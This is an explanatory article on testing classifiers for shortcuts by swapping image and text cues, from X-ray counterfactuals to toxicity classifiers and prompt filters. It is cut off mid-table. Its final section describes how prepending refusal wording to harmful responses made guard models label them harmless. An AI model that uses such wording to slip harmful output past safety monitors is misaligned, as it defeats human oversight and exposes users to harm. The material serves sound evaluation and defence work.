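Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table shows accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
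|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when fine texture was removed but lost most of it in the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. But EfficientNet, a convolutional network with a modern training recipe, still kept only 24.0 percent of its accuracy in the same shuffle.

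### Whether the two results conflict

A conflict test shows which cue a classifier follows when two cues point to different answers, while a suppression test shows how much its accuracy depends on one cue when the others stay in place. Suppose texture contributes 5 points towards an answer, shape contributes 4, and the classifier needs 3 to get it right. The classifier will follow texture in every conflict, but it can still answer correctly without texture because shape contributes enough points.

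But this difference can't fully explain the results. If a classifier of this kind fails without shape and succeeds without texture, then shape alone contributes enough points and texture alone contributes too few. Shape therefore contributes more, so the classifier should follow it when the two conflict. Removing shape hurt ResNet-50's performance more than removing texture did, but ResNet-50 followed texture when the two conflicted. So the two experiments can't have changed the same two cues to the same extent.

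One reason is that the two tests distinguish shape from texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a row of bottles as a texture and acknowledge that such textures can contain local shapes. A network that recognises the neck of a bottle would count as relying on texture in their test and on local shape in the other.

Another reason is that the suppression was uneven. Burgert and colleagues measured how much fine detail (for texture) and how much of the edges (for shape) survived their alterations, at nearly the same settings as in the experiment. Smoothing left 52 percent of the texture measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 percent of the shape measure. Uneven suppression could produce both results in the example above if a right answer needed 6 points instead of 3. Halving the texture would leave 6.5 points, which is enough, and removing the shape would leave 5, which isn't.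 Texture would still beat shape by 5 to 4 in a conflict. The two measures have different scales, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the drops in accuracy can't rank the cues unless the cues are suppressed equally.

Comparing people and networks on the same altered images is safer. When images were smoothed, people lost 2.1 percent of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20.5 percent. So the network depended on fine texture much more than people did, though it depended on local shape even more than on texture. Some of its losses may come from the alterations themselves, since shuffling tiles creates straight edges that don't occur in photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which could make networks trained with them look less reliant on shape.

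The experiments agree on more than their titles suggest. In both, the older networks used an object's overall shape much less than smaller details, and training the same architecture differently changed the result. Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the texture bias to the ImageNet data rather than to the design of the networks. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the smaller details are texture or local shape, which neither experiment settles.

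#### Other kinds of image

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled each accuracy so that chance is 0 and accuracy on unaltered images is 1:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance).

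Shuffling reduced accuracy most on ordinary photographs, while smoothing and greying had little effect. Medical classifiers generally depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Removing texture reduced their accuracy moderately on tissue and blood-cell images but had little effect on retina or skin images. Classifiers of satellite and aerial images depended most on texture and also lost accuracy without colour.

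None of these losses shows that a classifier uses a shortcut. The colour of a skin lesion can be a sign of disease, and the texture of a field can show that it is a field. Converting an image to greyscale removes diagnostic content along with any non-diagnostic tint from the camera, but a test for shortcuts has to change only non-diagnostic cues.

### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

The view of a chest X-ray is a cue that cannot be cut out of the image. In an AP image the beam passes from the patient's front to back, and in a PA image from back to front. Patients usually stand for a PA image, while those too ill to stand have an AP image. The view therefore often correlates with disease, but it doesn't change whether the patient has a pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around a lung).

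Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator called RadCF that can change the view. It treats an X-ray x as the product of a few recorded attributes and a code u for everything else about the image. With v for the view and a for the patient's sex, age and effusion status, it works in three steps:

1. Run the generator backwards to recover the code, u = f⁻¹(x, v, a).
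2. Replace v with the other view, v′.
3. Run the generator forwards to make the new image, x′ = f(u, v′, a).

The new image is a generated counterfactual, an estimate of how the same patient's X-ray would have looked from the other direction. Unlike pasting, this method can also change features that the view affects, such as the apparent size of the heart. It assumes that the recorded attributes cover everything that affects both the view and the rest of the image, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this probably isn't true of real data.

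#### The audit

They trained classifiers to detect effusion at ten levels of correlation between view and diagnosis. In the training set with the strongest correlation, 81.0 percent of PA images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6 percent of AP images. Predicting effusion for every PA image and no effusion for every AP image would be correct for 5,717 of the 5,904 images, or 97 percent. Xing and colleagues expect the opposite correlation in hospitals, with AP images more likely for patients who have effusions.

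They then changed the view in every test image. The flip rate rose from 11 percent at the lowest level to 47 percent at the highest. The rank correlation between the level and the flip rate was 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfectly consistent rise. As a control that didn't use a generator, they mirrored the original images, shifted them slightly or varied their brightness and contrast. The flip rate for these images stayed flat across the ten levels, so the more biased classifiers weren't more sensitive to image changes in general.

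At the lowest level, which Xing and colleagues call unbiased, 17.9 percent of PA images showed an effusion, compared with 9.9 percent of AP images. The 11 percent may therefore include some reliance on the view, as well as errors by the generator. The rise is stronger evidence than any single rate, because the same generator changed the test images at every level.

On real images, the classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. Xing and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy measures would have missed the shortcut. But on images with the same mix of views and disease as the most biased training set, a rule that used only the view would have an AUC of about 0.96. The biased classifiers' AUCs were much lower, which suggests that the correlation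 was weaker in the test images or that the classifiers used the view inconsistently. The AUC also declined as the bias grew. A developer could have noticed from this decline that something was wrong, but not that the view was the cause.

#### An earlier test with pacemakers

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), Weng, Pegios and colleagues ran a similar test with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. They added or removed pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays, and rulers in photographs of skin lesions. Unlike the view, these objects have outlines, so the method could restrict its changes to a small region.

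For each object, they trained classifiers on three datasets, in which 100, 75 or 50 percent of the images with the disease also contained the object. For pacemakers and enlarged hearts, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 in absolute terms. The 0.12 on balanced data does not by itself show that the classifier relied on pacemakers, because the signed changes mostly cancelled out, averaging −0.01 when a pacemaker was removed and −0.02 when one was added. In the classifier trained on the most biased data, removing a pacemaker lowered the probability by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. Reliance on the object should move the probability in a consistent direction, whereas random editing errors should largely cancel, which is another reason to average removals and additions separately.

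### Training and testing with different generators

Developers can also use generated images to remove a shortcut. For each training image, Xing and colleagues added a generated copy with the other view and the same diagnosis. They compared this method with duplicating images that had rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and with random alterations such as cropping and rotation.

| Training data | Flip rate, lowest bias | Flip rate, middle bias | Flip rate, highest bias | AUC on real images, highest bias |
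|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Random alterations | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.714 |
| Generated view changes | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.712 |

Training with generated view changes kept the flip rate low even at the highest bias. This would be weak evidence that the classifier ignores the view if the same generator made the training and test images. Suppose the generator leaves a faint pattern in every image. Each generated training image has the opposite view from its original but the same diagnosis, so a classifier could learn that PA means effusion when the pattern is absent and AP means effusion when it is present. When the generator changes the view of a test image, it also adds the pattern, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The flip rate is then zero even though the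 classifier uses only the view and the pattern.

A generator that leaves no such pattern would expose this classifier, because the first rule would apply both before and after the change. Xing and colleagues therefore train with one version of RadCF and test with another. Geirhos and colleagues took the same precaution with style transfer, making their training images with a fast method and their test images with a slower one.

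The separation in the X-ray experiment is only partial, because two versions of RadCF may leave similar patterns. The paper's appendix also lists different versions for the training and testing images, but its main text lists the testing version for both. If the main text is correct, the researchers did not take the precaution of using separate versions.

The results on real images don't show whether the classifier gave up the shortcut. At the highest bias, the classifier trained with generated images had an AUC of 0.712, hardly different from 0.703 without them, and both figures varied by about 0.04 between training runs. If the view still predicted the diagnosis in the test images, giving up the shortcut might not raise the AUC. A set of real X-rays in which view and diagnosis are unrelated would be a better check, as would a generator with a different design.

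### Checking a generated swap

#### The diagnosis is unchanged

If changing the view also adds or removes fluid around the lung (an effusion), a classifier that changes its answer may be right. Xing and colleagues checked for this with separate effusion classifiers and found the original effusion status in 72.6 percent of images after a change of view, compared with 82.7 percent after a change of age. The change of view may therefore have disturbed the signs of disease more, but the researchers also had to switch to a different effusion classifier when the view changed, which could account for part of the difference. Some of the mismatches must be errors by these classifiers, which had AUCs of only 0.86 on real PA images and 0.81 on real AP images.

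Weng and colleagues warn that a generator can learn the spurious correlation and then change the signs of disease along with the cue. They trained the classifier that guides their generator on images of diseased patients only, so it couldn't learn to associate the cue with the disease. A more direct check would be to have radiologists read the original and generated images without knowing which is which.

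#### The cue has changed

A generator that fails to change the cue makes a classifier look more robust than it is. If a share r of the changes succeed, and the failures leave the answer as it was, then

observed flip rate = r × flip rate with a perfect generator.

RadCF changed the view in 99.6 percent of images, according to a separate view classifier. Another generator that Xing and colleagues adapted changed it in only 60.0 percent, so a true flip rate of 47 percent would appear as 28 percent. Localised cues are harder to change, even for RadCF, which successfully added or removed medical devices in 72.9 percent of attempts.

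These success rates depend on which classifier measures them. When six public classifiers were used to score the same attempts to change effusion status, RadCF's success rate ranged from 32.0 to 47.2 percent. The classifiers ranked the generators similarly, so these checks are more reliable for comparing generators than for measuring exactly how often one succeeds.

A new view may also contain traces of the old one. In a version of RadCF, a simple classifier predicted the original view from the code u with an AUC of 0.967, although u should contain no information about that view. If these traces reach the new image, the test will underestimate reliance on the view, as it would if a rim of old background remained around a pasted bird.

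#### The generator leaves no mark

The control images in the X-ray audit never passed through the generator, so they can't show whether its artifacts affect the classifier. A better control is a null edit, in which the generator recreates the image with its original view. The null edit corresponds to a within-class exchange, so the tester can subtract its flip rate from the flip rate after a change of view.

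Xing and colleagues made null edits to measure how closely the copies resembled the originals. The version of RadCF they used for the audit had a median error of 0.015, where 0 means identical. A version that kept its original image compressor, trained on X-rays from a different hospital, had an error of 0.092 and visibly distorted the area around the lungs. According to the appendix, the training images came from this kind of generator, so they could plausibly contain a pattern that a classifier could learn.

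The classifier may respond to even a small error, so testers should also run the null edits through it. They can also train a second classifier to tell null edits from real images. If that classifier does clearly better than chance on new images, the generator leaves a detectable mark, and a low flip rate means little for any classifier trained on that generator's images.

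## Finding what can be exchanged in a text

The words that determine a text's label are harder to isolate than a bird in a photograph, which a program can outline. They may be spread over several sentences, and they may also convey the tone, the topic and the writer's style. Before exchanging everything else, a tester has to judge which words, or which properties of the words, the label doesn't depend on.

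A small mistake also does more damage in a text than in an image. A cut-out that loses part of a gull's wing still shows a gull, but deleting "not" from "The soup is not bad" reverses the opinion.

A tester cannot work from a fixed list of words that are safe to exchange, because harmfulness depends on how the words combine. "How do I kill a frozen process?" is a question about a computer, and it stays harmless if "stop" replaces "kill". In "How do I kill my boss?", the same replacement turns a harmful request into a harmless one.

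Whether a phrase matters also depends on what the classifier is supposed to predict. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used beer reviews that rate aroma separately from palate, which is how the beer feels in the mouth. A complaint about the smell is diagnostic for the aroma rating and non-diagnostic for the palate rating. They joined each palate review to an aroma review with the same rating and trained BERT to predict the palate rating. BERT was right on 91.2 percent of test texts built the same way, but on only 69.5 percent when the two ratings differed.

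The table lists units of text that a tester can exchange, from smallest to largest. The tester can take some replacements at random from another example, as in a swap test on images, but has to write others for each text.

| Unit | Example | Source of the replacement | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or identity term | "Anna's flight was late" becomes "Omar's flight was late" | random draw | the new term changes the meaning, or later pronouns no longer fit |
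| Sentence template | "Oslo is linked with Norway" becomes "There is a known tie between Oslo and Norway" | random draw, if both templates have the same slots | the template has a meaning of its own |
| Tone or register | "Send me the soup recipe" becomes "Would you kindly send me the soup recipe?" | written | the rewrite adds, drops or softens something |
| Opening or closing sentence | "I wrote this in Peru" becomes "I wrote this in Tokyo" | random draw, if the sentence stands alone | the sentence refers to the rest of the text or changes the task |
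| Format or surrounding document | a question moves from a chat message to a help-desk form | random draw | the form contains instructions that change the request |
| Pairing of prompt and response | "Yes, twice a day" moves from a question about watering ferns to one about feeding a cat | random draw, with a new label | the response means something else after the move |

### Names and identity terms

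*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language classifiers by changing their inputs. One of its invariance tests replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline. Its directional tests make changes that should move the answer a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, adding "You are lame." shouldn't make a message more positive. Both kinds of test work on unlabelled text because they only compare a classifier's answers before and after the change.

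Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment classifiers with CheckList in late 2019. Exchanging place names made them fail on 7.0, 14.8 and 20.8 percent of messages. A failure required both a new label and a change of more than 0.1 in the probability, which excludes tiny shifts that cross a threshold. Adding a negative phrase made one classifier's score more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6 percent of messages.

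Changing a person's name can preserve the correct label or reverse it, depending on where the change is made. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on deciding whether two questions are duplicates. If a tester changes the name in both questions, duplicates remain duplicates. If the tester changes it in only one, the questions are about different people and the answer should be "not duplicates". BERT failed 11.8 percent of the first kind of test and 35.1 percent of the second, and RoBERTa failed 9.4 and 30.1 percent, so the first test, which checks invariance, would have missed the larger weakness in both models if used alone.

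Identity terms, which are words for groups of people, matter especially for toxicity classifiers. These estimate how likely a comment is to seem rude or drive people out of a discussion. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained one that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. To measure the problem, they exchanged terms from a fixed list and averaged the absolute changes in score:

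gap(x) = average over exchanged versions x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

The average gap was 0.140 on short non-toxic comments. Replacing every listed term with the same placeholder before classification reduced it to zero, since the exchanged versions became identical. With this replacement, however, the classifier gave both example sentences a score of 0.61, so it would label both toxic at a threshold of 0.5. The zero gap also did not carry over to identity terms missing from the list, where the gap was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the original classifier.

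#### Terms that do change the label

Some exchanges of identity terms should change the score. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" removes a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer of them among non-toxic comments, so they measured toxic comments separately and found a gap in scores of 0.241. The larger gap for toxic comments doesn't show a stronger shortcut, because some of the changes in score are correct.

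Training a classifier to ignore the terms can also make it miss toxic comments. One version, whose scores barely changed when the terms were exchanged, missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of these, exchanging the term could change whether the comment was toxic. Restricting the test to non-toxic comments doesn't remove all such cases. Garg and colleagues note that exchanging one word turns "black power" into "white power", which is a white supremacist slogan.

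#### Edits that leave traces

A text may refer to a group without naming it. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways to remove references to a group from real comments. Three of the researchers rated the edits. An edit passed if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, kept the same label and had a similar enough meaning.

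For comments about Islam, replacing listed words with Christian counterparts produced an acceptable edit 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent for having a language model rewrite the comment and 33.0 percent for deleting the listed words. Word replacement did not have this advantage on comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, where both it and language model rewriting produced acceptable edits between 35 and 51 percent of the time. One reason is that a phrase such as "cisgender athletes" still alludes to transgender athletes. The language model sometimes found a replacement that nobody would have put on a list, for instance changing "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed".

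The choice of replacement also affected the measured reliance. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored comments about Islam 0.08 lower on average after word replacement and 0.15 lower after rewriting, counting only acceptable edits. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the classifier may treat all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, in which case swapping one religion for another would hide much of the effect. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods produced acceptable edits for different comments.

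### Sentence templates

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies whether language models associate topics with particular sentence structures. It defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, the template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

They trained OLMo-2 models, a family of open language models, to complete facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own template, worded neutrally to give no hint of the subject. They then tested the models on facts placed in another subject's templates. This is an across-class exchange in which the subject takes the place of the label.

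The largest model completed 94 percent of facts correctly in their own template and 40 percent in another subject's template. When antonyms replaced key words in the original template, it still gave the trained answer 93 percent of the time, so the changed meaning had almost no effect. With random words of the right parts of speech, it did so 13 percent of the time, so the grammatical pattern wasn't enough by itself. The model scored 84 percent on a paraphrase with a different structure, so losing the familiar template can't explain most of the fall to 40 percent. It seems more likely that the other subject's template led the model towards another kind of answer.

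#### Testing models that are already trained

For models trained by others, Shaib and colleagues don't know exactly which templates accompanied which subjects, so they infer this from the model's answers. They count a combination of input and template as in-domain if the model answers correctly with the template's original wording, and as cross-domain if it answers incorrectly. They then reword the templates and compare accuracy on the two sets. On a tweet sentiment classification task, OLMo-2-7B got 85 percent right in-domain and 48 percent cross-domain after key words were replaced with synonyms. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, got 69 and 36 percent.

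Sorting the examples this way can produce a gap even when the model has no shortcut. Suppose half of the combinations are easy, with a 90 percent chance of a correct answer under any wording, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. Subjects and templates have no association. Of the combinations answered correctly the first time, 90 percent are easy, so accuracy after rewording is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Of those answered incorrectly, 90 percent are hard, so accuracy after rewording is 18 percent, which is 64 points lower.

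The experiment with planted templates avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the templates before seeing any answers. For trained models, the gap is weaker evidence. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative for a separate reason. They couldn't confirm whether the model's training data included the templates.

### Added sentences

An opening or closing sentence is easy to exchange if it stands alone, but its replacement has to differ in the feature being tested. Zhou and colleagues began each restaurant or business review with a sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo." In the training data, reviews that named a country tended to have high ratings, and those that named a city tended to have low ones. BERT predicted 65.0 percent of the ratings correctly when the test reviews had the same association and 38.1 percent when the association was reversed.

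The countries and cities in the test texts hadn't appeared in training, so BERT must have learned to tell the two categories apart. A tester who replaced Tokyo with Paris could have found no effect and wrongly concluded that BERT didn't use the sentence. Replacing a city with a country would have revealed the shortcut.

### Tone and style

Tone usually runs through a whole text, so a tester can't move it from one example to another and needs each text rewritten. Researchers now mostly use language models for this. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied misinformation detectors, which classify news and social media posts as true or false. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite both true and false texts to be formal or informal, positive or negative, or simple or complex in vocabulary. Each property appeared with one label in the training data and with the other in the test data.

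Averaged over 16 datasets, a detector built on BERT was 78.1 percent accurate on the original texts, but only 8.8 percent accurate when the link between tone and label was reversed. Random guessing between two equally common labels would score about 50 percent, so the low score means that the detector followed the tone even when the content pointed to the other label. The result shows how easily a detector learns to rely on tone, but it doesn't measure how much detectors trained on ordinary data do so.

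Wan and colleagues studied cues already present in the data. They selected existing texts, without rewriting them, so that a cue had opposite associations with the label in training and testing. On Pheme, a collection of rumours, reversing the association between sentiment and truth lowered one detector's accuracy from 89.7 to 31.0 percent. However, these percentages would fit a test set of only 29 texts. True and false posts in Pheme as a whole have similar sentiment, so the selection created most of the association that the detector learned.

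Three experts also checked the rewrites. For tone, sentiment and word choice, their judgements agreed closely with the intended change, at 0.902 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model had to write like a young or an old person, or like a man or a woman, agreement was only 0.035. Reversing these cues lowered the trained detectors' accuracy by less than 8 percent, but this doesn't show that the detectors ignore a writer's age or sex, since the rewrites barely conveyed either.

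Llama 3 often refused to rewrite false texts in the voice of a particular kind of person. If refusals occur mostly for one label, they can create a new cue. Keeping the original text wherever the model refuses leaves edited true texts and unedited false ones, which a detector could tell apart by signs of editing. The same problem is likely when rewriting harmful prompts.

### Formats and prompt–response pairs

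Exchanging formats requires little or no rewriting, because the tester can copy a request word for word from one document into another. The request must still ask for the same thing in the new document. For example, "Your haircut is ridiculous" is an insult in a chat message, but in a form that asks whether a message is rude, it is an example for the reader to judge. Moving it there changes the task as well as the format, so the correct label may change too.

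To test a guard model that labels responses, a tester can keep the response and exchange the prompt. This is an invariance test only if the response alone determines the label, as a complete bread recipe does. A response like "Yes, twice a day" is unclear without its prompt, so the exchanged pair needs a new label. To tell the two kinds of response apart, the tester can have people label the responses without seeing the prompts and check whether they agree.

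Random pairs also tend to be incoherent, such as a bread recipe in reply to a question about taxes. Exchanging only prompts about the same subject makes the pairs more coherent, but it varies the cue less, as any restricted exchange does.

### Hiding the diagnostic content

A tester can also remove the diagnostic content and train a classifier on the rest, which is called a partial-input baseline. For tasks where the label depends on how two sentences relate, researchers have trained classifiers on the second sentence alone. If such a classifier does better than chance, the second sentence contains a cue to the label, such as the negation words that crowd workers used when writing contradictions. As with networks trained only on backgrounds, this result shows that the data contain a cue, but not whether a classifier that sees both sentences relies on it.

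A tester can test a trained classifier by giving it an input without the diagnostic content. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) includes a correction based on such inputs among the methods it compares. The classifiers judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each text ended with an opinion such as "I think this solution is correct", which predicted the label in training. The researchers replaced the solution with "[solution omitted]", recorded the values the classifier gave for the opinion alone, and divided its ordinary probabilities by them to cancel the opinion's influence.

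The correction hardly helped on test texts where the opinions predicted the opposite label, raising the average AUC from 0.062 to 0.111 for models trained to predict both the texts and the labels. It worked much better on biographies in which a person's gender predicted their occupation, where it raised the AUC from 0.271 to 0.933. For the partial inputs there, the researchers had written short biographies that didn't mention the person's work. The correction probably worked better in this case because a biography without an occupation still looks like a biography, while a missing solution is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If so, neutral content makes a better partial input than a blank.

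### Rewriting a text into every version

Matton and colleagues also propose a way to reduce a classifier's reliance on a known cue without retraining it. For each text, an editor produces one version for every value of the cue, such as a biography about a man and the same biography about a woman. The classifier M scores each version, and the method takes a weighted average:

averaged score = sum over values s of w(s) × M(text with the cue set to s)

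If the editor works perfectly, it produces the same set of versions whichever value of the cue the original text had. With fixed weights, the average is also the same, so the result is invariant to the cue.

#### What averaging does to the probabilities

Matton and colleagues assume that, within each label, the cue is independent of the rest of the content. An ideal classifier then satisfies

log-odds for a version = log-odds from the content + λ(s)

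where the log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and λ(s) depends only on how common the cue is under each label. In their biographies, 95 percent of the attorneys in the training data were men and 95 percent of the paralegals were women. The cue therefore changes the odds by the same factor of 19 as the Waterbirds backgrounds, with the male version lowering the odds of "paralegal" and the female version raising them.

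Suppose somebody's work history alone gives a probability of 80 percent for "paralegal", or odds of 4 to 1. The classifier gives the male version about 17 percent and the female version about 99 percent, for an average of 58 percent. This average is too low, but a biography with stronger evidence for "paralegal" would still get a higher one, so equal weights rank biographies correctly even though the probabilities are wrong. To correct the probabilities, the researchers can weight each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text, if a set of checks suggests that these weights are reliable.

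The equation also supports scoring swap tests in log-odds, which reveal effects on scores that are already close to 0 or 1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 looks small as a probability, but in log-odds it is 2.4, the same as a rise from 0.50 to about 0.92. If the assumptions hold, changing the cue should shift the log-odds by the same amount in every text. Widely varying shifts suggest that the editor changed something else or that the classifier combines the cue with the content in a more complicated way.

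#### Results on three kinds of test data

The table shows average AUCs for six language models trained on texts and labels with the spurious correlation. For the middle rows of each task, a procedure chose between equal and model-based weights. The last rows show results for the same models trained on data without the correlation.

| Task and method | Cue reversed | Cue unrelated to label | Cue as in training |
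|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, original text | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 |
| Maths, averaged versions | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Maths, balanced training | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| Occupation, original text | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 |
| Occupation, averaged versions | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.921 |
| Occupation, balanced training | 0.938 | 0.949 | 0.958 |

The paper's main results use the reversed cue, which makes the improvement look largest. For maths, averaging raises the AUC by 0.66 when the cue is reversed and by 0.16 when the cue is unrelated to the label, but lowers the AUC by 0.24 when the cue still works as it did in training.

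#### What the editor has to get right

The theory assumes that the editor sets the cue to the requested value, leaves the diagnostic content unchanged, and produces texts that could have occurred in the training data. The model-based weights also require that versions differ in likelihood only because of the cue, not because one is longer or clumsier. The maths task easily meets the first two requirements because a program only has to replace the final sentence.

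Biographies are harder. Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, changed pronouns, titles and first names, including names inside email addresses. Another model, Claude Sonnet, judged each rewrite. Opus had one chance to correct a rewrite that failed, and the researchers discarded any that still failed or didn't pass automatic checks, such as a limit on changes in length. They included a paralegal's biography in the test set only if Opus could produce male, female and neutral versions of it. The results therefore don't show how well the method works on biographies that are difficult to edit.

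The same editing process produced much of the test data. The set with the reversed cue needed 276 male paralegals, but only 48 of the original paralegal biographies were about men, so at least 228 were edited. The same calculation gives at least 228 edited biographies of female attorneys, so at least 456 of the 582 texts were edited. Testing on these texts could favour a method that uses the same editor, just as testing X-ray classifiers with the generator that made their training images could favour those classifiers. But the averaged scores did about as well on the set with the original association, which needed far fewer edits, so traces of editing probably don't explain the result.

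### A swap test for a prompt filter

Suppose a developer trained a prompt filter on data in which most harmful requests were chat messages and most harmless ones came in help-desk forms. A swap test can check whether the filter relies on the format:

1. Collect 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with half of each in chat messages and half in forms. This gives four cells of 100 prompts.
2. Separate each request from its surroundings, such as a greeting or the fields of a form. Exclude surroundings that give a purpose or an instruction.
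3. Put each request into surroundings drawn at random from the other format. As a control, also put it into different surroundings of the same format.
4. Have people label the new prompts without seeing the originals or the filter's answers.
5. Run the filter on all versions and compare its answers.

Every request now exists in both formats. Suppose the filter blocks the following shares:

| Request | In a chat message | In a form |
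|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96% | 71% |
| Harmless | 12% | 3% |

Comparing across a row shows the effect of format. Putting harmful requests into forms lowers the share blocked by 25 percentage points. Comparing down a column is the partner test, and it shows that the filter also responds strongly to the request itself. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem. If it had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with 95 percent of each in their usual format, the filter would be about 96 percent accurate.

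The differences in the table are net changes, so the tester should also count flips for individual requests and subtract the flip rates of the same-format control. If the filter provides a score, the tester should also measure the change in log-odds. Harmful requests that the filter newly allows and harmless ones that it newly blocks need separate rates because the two errors have different consequences.

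#### How wrong labels inflate the flip rate

Some exchanges will change the correct label by accident, for example because a field in the form makes a vague request look innocent. The test then counts a correct change of answer as a failure. If a share e of the exchanges change the correct label,

observed flip rate = (1 − e) × flip rate on valid exchanges + e × flip rate on the others.

Suppose a filter flips on 2 percent of valid exchanges and correctly changes its answer on 90 percent of those that alter the label. If e, the share that alter the label, is 9 percent, the observed flip rate is 0.91 × 2 + 0.09 × 90, or about 10 percent, which is five times the true rate. That value of e is realistic, since people who checked the misinformation rewrites agreed with the intended labels 91.2 percent of the time, although some of the mismatches may have been their own mistakes.

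Wrong labels can also make a worse filter look better. If a filter still changed its answer on 2 percent of valid exchanges, but on only 20 percent of the exchanges that alter the label, its observed flip rate would fall to about 4 percent. The rate is lower because the filter is less sensitive to whether a request is harmful.

Checking the labels helps, but a few missed errors can still distort a low flip rate. If the check catches 80 percent of the altered labels and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the valid exchanges, about 2 percent of the remaining exchanges still have the wrong label. This raises the better filter's observed flip rate to 3.8 percent, nearly twice the true rate.

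A language model can check many more prompts than people can, but it may share the filter's shortcut. If it also tends to label requests in forms as harmless, it will report that moving a harmful request into a form changed the label. The tester would then discard the exchanges that could have exposed the shortcut. To detect this, people should label a random sample from each of the four cells, including exchanges that the model rejected. The tester should also report how many exchanges were discarded or refused in each cell, because a model that refuses harmful requests could leave mostly mild ones in the test.

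## Guard models tested by adding and rewording text

A guard model that screens responses needs training examples of both harmful and harmless answers to harmful prompts. Developers often get the harmless answers from language models with safety training, which mostly refuse such prompts, and the harmful ones from models without it. As a result, refusals are nearly always labeled harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how often refusals have this label in two training sets, GR-Train and WildGuardMix. The training part of WildGuardMix, which comes from *WildGuard* (2024), includes 37,976 prompt-response pairs. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

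| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A rule that labels every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right on 18,992 of the 21,286 WildGuardMix responses (89 percent) and 93 percent of the time on GR-Train. The rule fails when a response contains a refusal but also provides the harmful content.

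The table may make such mixed responses look rarer than they are. It counts responses labeled "refusal", but a response that refuses in one sentence and complies in the rest could be labeled "compliance". The counts therefore show a strong association between refusing and the harmless label, but not how often refusal wording appears in harmful training examples.

### Harmful responses with refusal wording added

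To test whether guards had learned the shortcut, Feng and colleagues took the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix. They added a short refusal to each response and left the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged. They tested three refusals separately, based on the most frequent wording in WildGuardMix. For comparison, they added three control sentences in the same place: an announcement that the requested information would follow, a sentence mentioning safety, and a fact about geography.

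A response counts as flipped if the guard labelled the original harmful and at least one of the three altered versions harmless. The table gives the share of all harmful responses that flipped and the average for a single refusal. The number in each guard's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Guard | Average for one refusal | Any of three refusals | Any of three controls |
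|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train* | | | |
| WildGuard-7B | 26.45% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
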